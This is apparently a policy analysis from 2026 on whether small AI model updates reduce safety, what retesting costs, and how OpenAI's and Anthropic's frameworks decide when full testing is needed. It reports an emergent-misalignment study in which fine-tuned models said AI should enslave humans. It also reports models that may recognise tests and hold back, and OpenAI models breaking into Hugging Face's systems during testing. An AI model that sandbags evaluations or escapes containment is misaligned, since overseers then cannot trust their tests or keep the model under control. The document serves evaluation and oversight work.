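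Those models are now old, and later work questions whether the effect is inevitable. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on similar harmless data while varying the training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Better settings cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. The researchers attributed much of the damage to poor training choices. They detected refusals by searching answers for stock phrases, which can misjudge a politely worded refusal or a vague answer. Even so, their result suggests that two updates made with the same data could have quite different effects on safety.

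Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The team's January 2026 version in *Nature* reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

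In the team's control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it to teach a security class. The misalignment therefore seems to have come more from the apparent intention behind the examples than from the code itself. The study shows that a test limited to the skill a developer set out to change can miss the most serious effect. It doesn't show that any small update is dangerous, because the flawed code was not harmless training data.

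These percentages don't apply directly to a developer's own updates. The experimenters fine-tuned finished models without adding safety examples, whereas OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4o included reward signals for safety. A developer that mixes safety data into every round will presumably lose less safety. The experiments apply more directly to companies that fine-tune a model they have bought or downloaded. For a developer, they mainly undermine the argument that tests can be skipped because an update must be safe if its training data contained nothing harmful. A developer could make that argument for the hypothetical Update A, which adds three points to a coding score.

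### Compressed models

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by lowering the precision of the weights (quantisation) or by removing some of them (pruning). Either method can preserve a model's average score on ordinary benchmarks, so a provider might regard the compressed copy as the same model.

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) examined three language models and five compression methods, measuring eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and resistance to adversarial inputs. Models quantised to 4 bits per weight largely kept the original models' results, and moderate quantisation even improved some measures of ethics and fairness. At 3 bits, trustworthiness fell significantly. Pruning did more damage than quantisation, even when the researchers removed only half of the weights.

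Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues compared compressed models with their originals and found many "flips", where a right answer had become wrong or a wrong one right. Accuracy barely changed because the flips in each direction roughly cancelled out. The study used benchmark questions, not harmful requests. If refusals flip in the same way, a compressed model could refuse as often as the original and still answer some dangerous requests that the original refused.

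These studies used open models much smaller than today's frontier systems, and compression methods have changed since. They support only the limited conclusion that mild quantisation often does little harm, while aggressive compression can do a lot. An outsider can't tell from a model's name or benchmark score how heavily the provider has compressed it.

### Updates that improved safety or changed little

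The tools that can weaken a model's safeguards can also strengthen them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques and says the improvement held up over longer tasks. However, Astra was a new generation of model, so the comparison is weak evidence about small updates.

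The version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI made for everyday conversations in ChatGPT is a closer example. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that it hallucinated much less and resisted jailbreaks better. On harmful requests that combined text and images, it did better than GPT-6 Sol overall but slightly worse on extremism. It also refused slightly more legitimate requests in a difficult test set. A single verdict of "safer" or "less safe" would hide these mixed results. The everyday version's better jailbreak resistance also contrasts with the regressions OpenAI had found in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released a week earlier under the same version number.

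Some updates show little change on most measures. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the same safeguard design can produce different results on a different model. The GPT-6.2 card's finding of similar performance on most alignment evaluations is better evidence because it compares how the models behaved.

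Thezvi disputes that similar scores mean similar safety. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and the challenge they have to meet to grow, so he thinks an unchanged score means not keeping up with that challenge. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, which gives his view some support because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in normal use. But recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, and the argument could be used to dismiss almost any reassuring result.

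The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how far testers can disagree about one update. The model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests for the "High" threshold. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found gains on some measures and losses on others. Thezvi suspects that the model recognized it was being tested and held back, deliberately or not. More simply, the evaluators may have measured different skills. Either way, a developer that had run only OpenAI's tests could have concluded that the update added no biological risk.

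### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

The known incidents aren't enough to work out what share of updates make a model less safe. The answer depends heavily on what counts as an update. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o and had publicly withdrawn one for sycophancy, which would suggest a failure rate of about 20%. The rate would be far lower if it included every change developers make to prompts, tools and serving software, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of those changes there are.

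The number of failures is just as uncertain. People noticed the GPT-4o and Grok incidents because the bad answers were public and easy to recognise. If an update made a model slightly more likely to help with a dangerous biology question, few users would discover it, and they might have good reason to keep quiet. Known incidents therefore probably overrepresent faults of tone and speech compared with faults in dangerous capabilities.

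Developers also decide which failures to disclose. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision when a launch was already planned and the Wall Street Journal was reporting on the decision. The public may never hear about a candidate model that a developer rejects earlier. Counting these rejections would raise the share of attempted updates that go wrong, but they would also be evidence that testing works, so failed candidates should be counted separately from unsafe releases.

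Estimating how often small updates make models less safe would require a developer to run the same safety tests before and after every update, including those it considered trivial, and to publish all the results. The tests would also have to be sensitive enough to detect small changes. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process in April 2025, so even its complete test results would have shown that month's update as a success.

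## What does each round of retesting cost, and how do the costs add up?

A developer can rerun a standard automated test on an updated model for hundreds or thousands of dollars. Red-teaming and human studies cost far more because they need specialists, and they can delay a release for weeks. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, delay and a shortage of specialists probably matter more than the cost of the tests.

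### Building the tests

Some testing costs stay the same however many updates a developer makes. The developer has to write tasks and scoring software, set up isolated computers and often collect human results for comparison. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, did this for RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Experts made 71 attempts for the human comparison, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face. In a different study, METR valued skilled work at $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the experts' time would have cost up to about $85,000.

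Realistic hacking tests can cost much more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said his team would need to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the testing itself.

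Hacking tests also need secure containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. A developer has to pay for isolation that can hold the model and for staff to monitor each run.

These fixed costs don't depend on the number of updates, but they recur because developers have to replace tests as models outgrow them. Cisco built a new internal cybersecurity benchmark because it had no better way to measure its latest models, and its chief AI scientist told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

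### Running automated tests on a new version

One pass through a public benchmark usually costs little in computing. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. They cut the time needed from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual computers at once. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

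Longer tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of code-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars. A version with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, including grading. METR allowed up to $10,000 for a single run when it tested whether agents could speed up the training of a small language model.

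The scaffolding can affect the cost more than the model does. In a Hugging Face comparison on one set of web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time. A developer retesting an update therefore needs to use the same scaffolding as for the reference model. Otherwise, both the cost and the score could change for reasons unrelated to the update.

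These prices give only a rough idea of what a safety test costs. Most of the benchmarks measure general skills rather than a model's ability to help with weapons or attacks. The researchers also paid public prices for most of the models, while a developer testing its own model pays only for the chips and electricity.

### Variants, effort settings and repeated runs

One version number can cover many configurations. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.4 in standard, Pro, mini and nano variants. It also lists results for GPT-5.2 at four effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. A developer with four variants and four settings would have to run each test 16 times to cover every combination. At $800 for each run of all eight leaderboard benchmarks, the total would be $12,800.

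A model's answers vary between runs, so testers also need to repeat each test, which multiplies the cost again. On one customer-service benchmark, agents' success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when they had to be consistent over eight runs. Running each of the 16 configurations eight times would raise the cost from $12,800 to about $102,000.

The amount of computing allowed for each task has a similar effect. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied this limit and estimated the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the limit was raised from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. A test with the lower limit could therefore have badly understated what the model could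 do. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit can also hide the difference between an update and its reference model.

AISI's analysis covered 78 hacking tasks. If a model used its full allowance on each, one pass would take 195 million tokens at the lower limit and 3.9 billion at the higher one. At $15 per million input tokens, the price Hugging Face gives for Claude Opus 4.1, an August 2025 model, the pass would cost about $2,900 at the lower limit and $58,500 at the higher one. The real cost could be lower, since many attempts end early and providers often discount repeated input, or higher, since output tokens cost more.

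Developers can save money by using fewer tasks. Researchers have cut the computing needed for sets of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best general method gives only a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction, because each task is long. *EarlyEval* proposes stopping an agent's run once software can predict the result. These methods mainly aim to preserve success rates and rankings, and could do so while missing a rare dangerous success.

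### Specialists and review

Expert red-teaming and human studies can share one budget line because people's time is the main cost of both. Developers rarely publish what they spend on either, but the GPT-5 system card gives some idea of the scale. It states that Microsoft's AI red team had more than 70 experts examine several checkpoints over several weeks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If each expert worked only one 40-hour week at $150 an hour, the labour would cost $420,000. Human studies add the cost of participants and sometimes a laboratory.

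METR was offering evaluation specialists up to $503,000 a year in August 2026, according to a Business Insider interview relayed by the Chinese finance site 金融界 (*年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). A salary of that size would pay for about 600 median runs of the eight leaderboard benchmarks.

After the tests, staff must interpret the results and decide whether to release the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models, and that some add reviewers to check the methods and conclusions. This work recurs with each full assessment, and automating the tests does little to reduce it.

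Outside evaluation may not add a large fee. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR receives free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies. METR says donations fund its work. The developer still pays to run the model and for staff to arrange access and answer questions. Commercial evaluators presumably charge for their work, but their prices are mostly private.

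### An invented year of ten updates

Suppose a developer ships ten updates in a year. In this invented example, it spends $3 million on building and maintaining tests, $0.2 million per update on automated tests, and $1.5 million per update on deep tests (red-teaming, human studies and expert review) when it runs them. The developer could run every test on all ten updates, or limit the deep tests to two of them.

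| Cost | Deep tests for all ten updates | Deep tests for two updates |
|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining tests | $3M | $3M |
| Automated tests | $2M | $2M |
| Deep tests | $15M | $3M |
| Total | $20M | $8M |

Deep tests make up three-quarters of the larger bill. Making the automated tests twice as efficient would save $1 million a year, less than the developer would save by skipping deep tests on one update.

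Testing several configurations of a model could reduce the percentage saved. If $0.2 million covered only one configuration and the developer had six to test, automated testing would cost $12 million a year. The total bill would rise to $30 million, or to $18 million with deep tests limited to two updates. That limit would still save $12 million, but this would be 40% of the bill instead of 60%.

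The invented totals seem plausible in size. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier tentatively estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, though he was not estimating one developer's budget.

Neither total would be a heavy burden for the largest companies. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Twenty million dollars is 0.1% of OpenAI's figure and 0.03% of Anthropic's. Revenue isn't profit, and both companies spend heavily on computing, but a saving of $12 million is unlikely to determine how either one tests its models.

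Testing costs matter more for smaller organisations. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so a $20 million testing bill would equal 20% to 40% of that cost. Much smaller bills matter to academic groups. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000. Researchers could share detailed results to avoid paying for the same runs again, but most publish only a final score.

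### One queue or several teams

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a developer can complete mostly automated comparisons within days. For a model close to a danger threshold, deeper tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if they find something that needs investigation. For outside evaluators, the EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, says that this much time is often necessary, but only for "substantially novel systems", so a minor update might need less.

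Epoch AI dates GPT-5.3 Codex to February 5, 2026 and GPT-5.4 to March 5, exactly four weeks later. A team that spent 20 business days, or four weeks, testing each model in turn would have had no free time between them.

How much this slows releases depends on the number of testing teams. With enough teams, a developer can start testing each model as soon as it is ready and release it four weeks later. With one team, a test can't start until the previous one is finished. The table compares the two arrangements for OpenAI's releases in early 2026, assuming that each model was ready on its actual release date, needed another four weeks of testing and passed. GPT-5.4 mini and nano count as one test.

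| Model | Ready | Released with parallel teams | Released with one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5 | March 5 | March 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5 | April 2 | April 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini and nano | March 17 | April 14 | April 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | May 21 | May 28 |

With parallel teams, every model comes out 28 days late, but the gaps between releases stay the same, so after the first four weeks customers receive as many new models per year as before. With one team, the small models are 44 days late because the team has to test GPT-5.4 first, and testing the small models then delays GPT-5.5.

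One team can complete about 13 four-week tests a year. OpenAI's changelog lists new text models on 17 dates, which were on average just under 28 days apart. The team could barely keep up with that pace, even without sick leave or a failed test. Because releases come at irregular intervals, new models would often arrive while the team was busy, and it would have almost no spare time to clear the backlog.

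Testing models in parallel removes the queue but needs more people. At OpenAI's release pace, four-week tests would keep one team busy on average, but two or three models would sometimes need testing at once. The developer would have to pay for a second team that was often idle, or borrow specialists from other work.

### What a four-week delay gives up

Suppose one developer holds back a model for four weeks and its rivals don't change their plans. The Decoder reported that the median lead on Epoch's index was seven weeks, so the delay would cut a lead of that length to three weeks. A model that would have led for less than four weeks might never lead.

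The delay could cost far more than the tests. If an update would raise a developer's $20 billion annual revenue by 1%, a four-week delay would cost the developer about $15 million in sales, roughly nine times the $1.7 million it spends testing an update in the invented year. The 1% is also invented, and many small updates may bring in no extra revenue. But losses like this could lead a company to resist extra weeks of testing even if the tests were free.

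A four-week delay looks less important when measured against the general pace of progress. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That is about one point every four weeks, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. However, delaying a release withholds its whole improvement, which can be much larger than one point. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

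The argument that delay helps rivals is also weaker when the rivals are Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Epoch AI also found that the best models with downloadable weights, which come from several countries, have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If developers test in parallel, a four-week delay doesn't accumulate from one release to the next, so it would use up only part of either lead. American companies are much closer to one another, and a four-week delay could change which of them is ahead.

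Developers can reduce the delay by testing while they do other launch work. If preparing the product takes three weeks, four weeks of testing delays the launch by only one. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release. SecureBio finished assessing two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 two weeks before its launch. The drawback of starting early is that the developer may still change the model. Late results leave less time to fix a problem without moving the launch date.

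The Frontier Model Forum describes another way to overlap testing with other work. When early tests suggest little risk, a developer can release the model to trusted partners or limit how much each user can do with it while the developer finishes its evaluations. Some customers get the model sooner, and the developer gets evidence from real use. This approach protects much less against sudden, severe harm or harm from the model acting by itself.

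A delay would also matter less if it applied to every leading developer. If they all waited four weeks, the order of releases would stay the same and each model would lead for as long as before. But the rule might favour large companies, which could afford parallel testing teams, while a smaller rival with one team would face a growing queue of tests.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, questions the focus on launch dates. He argues that a capable misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal testing, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Testing during training could catch such problems earlier and shorten the wait before launch. But it could also interrupt training, so some of the delay would move to an earlier stage.

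### How much time outside evaluators get

Published access times are mostly well below 20 business days. miclchen compiled them from system cards and evaluators' own reports with the help of an AI model, then spot-checked them. The table lists some of the entries for 2025 and 2026, with their source documents. SecureBio and METR are independent organisations, and AISI is part of the UK government.

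| Model | Evaluator | Reported time | Original document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | One week for most of the work | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
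| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |

The longest period, METR's three weeks with GPT-5, is 15 business days. It would be 20 business days if METR's access lasted until the release, which is unclear from the public documents. The periods also aren't all measured in the same way. For o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted only business days.

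Many developers don't publish access times, so the list may not be typical. But testers interviewed by Axios in July 2026 also said they were getting much less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model, so they quickly reached its usage limits and couldn't finish large evaluations before the launch. More staff wouldn't solve that problem, but the developer could by raising the limits.

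Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch, and had less time than that for testing. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo gave Anthropic no formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

Evaluators are also short of people. METR had 35 staff in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but couldn't find enough qualified researchers, 金融界 reported. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes the same concern but relies on the same interview, so it isn't independent confirmation. Barnes also has an interest in seeing her field grow, but salaries of up to half a million dollars suggest that the shortage is real.

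METR's public record is consistent with limited capacity. The list of model evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has no entries between GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, although OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between those dates. METR may have lacked staff, time or access, or chosen to work on something else. From August to October, it was also conducting a broader assessment of developers' risks.

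Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a different reason for the short windows and limited access: developers give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator in that position can't easily insist on four weeks, even if it has the money and staff to use them.

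## Which changes trigger full testing under developers' own policies?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind once used numbers to decide when a model needed new tests for dangerous capabilities. They have since replaced those numbers with phrases such as "significantly more capable", and each company decides what its phrase means. Their policies are voluntary and deal mainly with catastrophic risks. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

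### The early numbers

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three based their triggers on effective computing power, or effective compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a time limit to catch improvements from fine-tuning.

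| Developer | First trigger for new tests | Time between compute triggers if effective compute grew ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | 3.8 months |
| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, or three months | 7.6 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | 9.8 months |

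Effective compute accounts for both the number of calculations used to train a model and improvements in training methods. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer performs three times as many calculations and new methods make each one three times as productive, so effective compute rises ninefold.

In its first policy, Anthropic suggested measuring effective compute through a model's error in predicting text. A developer can train several models with one fixed method and plot how the error falls as computing power rises. The developer then measures a new model's error and reads off the curve how much computing power the fixed method would have needed to match it. New tests are due if that amount is four times the figure for the last model tested.

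Under a rule like this, most releases don't trigger full testing. The recent median gap between Anthropic's releases is 41 days. At the ninefold rate, effective compute would grow by about 28% in that time, so roughly every sixth release would reach the fourfold trigger. Real growth is less even because a new base model can bring a large jump.

Anthropic chose its fourfold trigger to fit within a safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a dangerous level, so developers could increase a passing model's effective compute fourfold before the next test without reaching that level. But in its policy history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk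 minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Still, without a reliable buffer, there was no strong reason to prefer a fourfold trigger to a threefold or eightfold one.

The time limit had problems too. Anthropic completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, using the extra days to improve how it drew out the model's abilities. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

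### Why effective compute became a poor guide

Effective compute is most useful when progress comes from larger or better-trained base models. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving long problems without making it much better at predicting ordinary text, so a curve based on prediction error may hardly show the improvement. Counting training calculations doesn't solve this, because post-training has usually needed far fewer of them than pre-training.

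Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic had to run a comprehensive assessment once six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. This guaranteed an occasional test, but the interval was the same whether the model had changed little or its reasoning had advanced substantially.

Effective compute does not count changes made outside the model's weights. Giving a model new tools or letting it run longer adds no training compute, but AISI found that one model could complete much longer hacking tasks when it had more tokens to use. A trigger based on effective compute would therefore miss the hypothetical Update C.

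OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction error that Anthropic suggested in 2023, so the two measures rank models in the same order when the text and tokens are the same.

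InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity still misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. He also said that the figures were hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The company proposed using perplexity to decide when the whole industry should need stronger safeguards, not which updates to retest. As a trigger for retesting, it would probably work well for new base models and badly for new post-training.

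### OpenAI's four kinds of covered deployment

OpenAI removed the twofold trigger in version 2 of its framework, dated April 15, 2025. The new version covers a deployment, whether new or updated, if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the associated risks. A Safeguards Report describes how a deployment could cause severe harm, what protections OpenAI has put in place and how well they work. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

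- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including a significant agent that only staff use
- a significant change in the conditions of an existing model's deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply
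- an incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

The framework sets two thresholds in each of its three risk areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

The condition about existing safeguards could exempt substantial improvements. Suppose OpenAI has rated a model High in biology and documented suitable safeguards. An update that improves the model's biology skills but has no plausible chance of reaching Critical would not meet the general rule for that risk. OpenAI would have to assess the update only if another part of the rule applied, such as if it considered the update a new frontier model. The framework's definition of a frontier model is too imprecise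 to tell whether every point release counts as one.

No later version of Astra can cross a higher cybersecurity threshold, because Astra has already reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had met this threshold, meaning that it could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Further improvement at hacking could still make the existing safeguards inadequate.

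A footnote relaxes the rules for versions that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing a model it has found to be below High. These ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. The footnote doesn't apply to versions of models already at High or Critical, which make up a growing share of OpenAI's most powerful models. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber was rated Critical in November 2026, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High.

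### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

Once the framework covers a model, OpenAI starts with scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of skills that serve as proxies for a dangerous capability, such as answering questions about each stage of making a biological weapon. Before testing, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each evaluation, a score suggesting the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Testers use the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that rarely refuses.

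OpenAI compiles the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, it can recommend no further action. It can also ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence.

Deep dives include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI uses them to check whether the scalable evaluations reached the right conclusion, but the framework does not require one for every covered model. A full assessment under this policy can therefore consist of automated tests and an internal review. In the invented year of ten updates, such an assessment would cost much less than the deep tests that made up most of the bill. For a minor update, cost and delay may depend mostly on whether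 the group requests a deep dive.

The framework treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. OpenAI promises to monitor new ways of drawing out capabilities, to reassess its evaluations as needed, and to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. These commitments could each lead to new work without a model update, but they have no fixed schedule.

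### The problem with an "unexpectedly significant" gain

OpenAI's rule for incremental updates is partly circular, because OpenAI must assess an update if its capabilities have increased unexpectedly, but may need to test the update to discover the increase. For example, if an engineer expects an update to score three points higher on a coding benchmark and it does, the engineer has seen nothing unexpected, even if the same training made the model much better at finding security flaws.

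OpenAI has some evidence about a model before it begins the framework's tests. Developers routinely measure general skills during training, and a surprising result could prompt someone to look further. OpenAI can also use forecasts, because the framework lets it select checkpoints for testing during development if it expects a severe risk. These signals are more useful when dangerous skills improve along with general ones than when an update improves a narrow skill.

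The simplest solution would be to run the scalable evaluations on every update that changes the weights and use the results to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. Their cost would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. But the framework requires these evaluations only for covered models, so it doesn't specify what evidence OpenAI needs to decide that an update isn't covered. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in ambiguous cases, but someone has to notice the ambiguity and bring it to the group.

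The word "unexpectedly" is also a problem because, read literally, it limits the example to incremental updates whose large gains OpenAI hadn't planned. OpenAI probably didn't intend to leave out planned gains, since an update with one could still meet the general rule or count as a new frontier model. The example would have been clearer with "significant" alone.

### Has OpenAI published its new framework?

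OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. The announcement followed the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader tightening of its standards.

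By the end of November, OpenAI had apparently not published the new version of its framework, and its November rating of GPT-6 Cyber still used the High and Critical levels. In April 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. OpenAI had not promised the update, but the delay means it has been managing its most dangerous models with a public policy that it considers out of date.

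OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

These reviews depend on who will gain access to a model, so they partly avoid the circular test. Newly trained weights would have to pass each review before reaching customers, even if no one expected a gain. The stages help less once a model is public, because editing its system prompt or giving it a new tool doesn't move it to another stage. OpenAI could still decide to review such a change.

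OpenAI is also relying more on monitoring models while they run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a system in which classifiers flag suspicious activity and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI designed the system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Monitoring can catch problems that no trigger was written to cover, but only after the updated model has started to act.

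### Anthropic's move from "notably" to "significantly"

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. Under the policy's definition, a model qualified if automated tests in relevant risk areas showed an increase equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

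This arrangement largely avoided OpenAI's circularity, because Anthropic ran inexpensive tests before deciding whether a model needed the more expensive full process. It also compared each new model with the last one that had been through that process, so a series of small improvements could together trigger full testing even if none was notable alone.

Anthropic was already relying more on judgement before it replaced version 2 of its policy. In February 2026 it reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6, a point release.

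Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026 and moved the main safety analysis to a regular schedule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's publicly deployed models, how they could cause catastrophic harm, the measures against that harm and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk. As of version 3.1, in April, Anthropic also had to publish a discussion when it released a model "significantly more capable" than those it had already covered.

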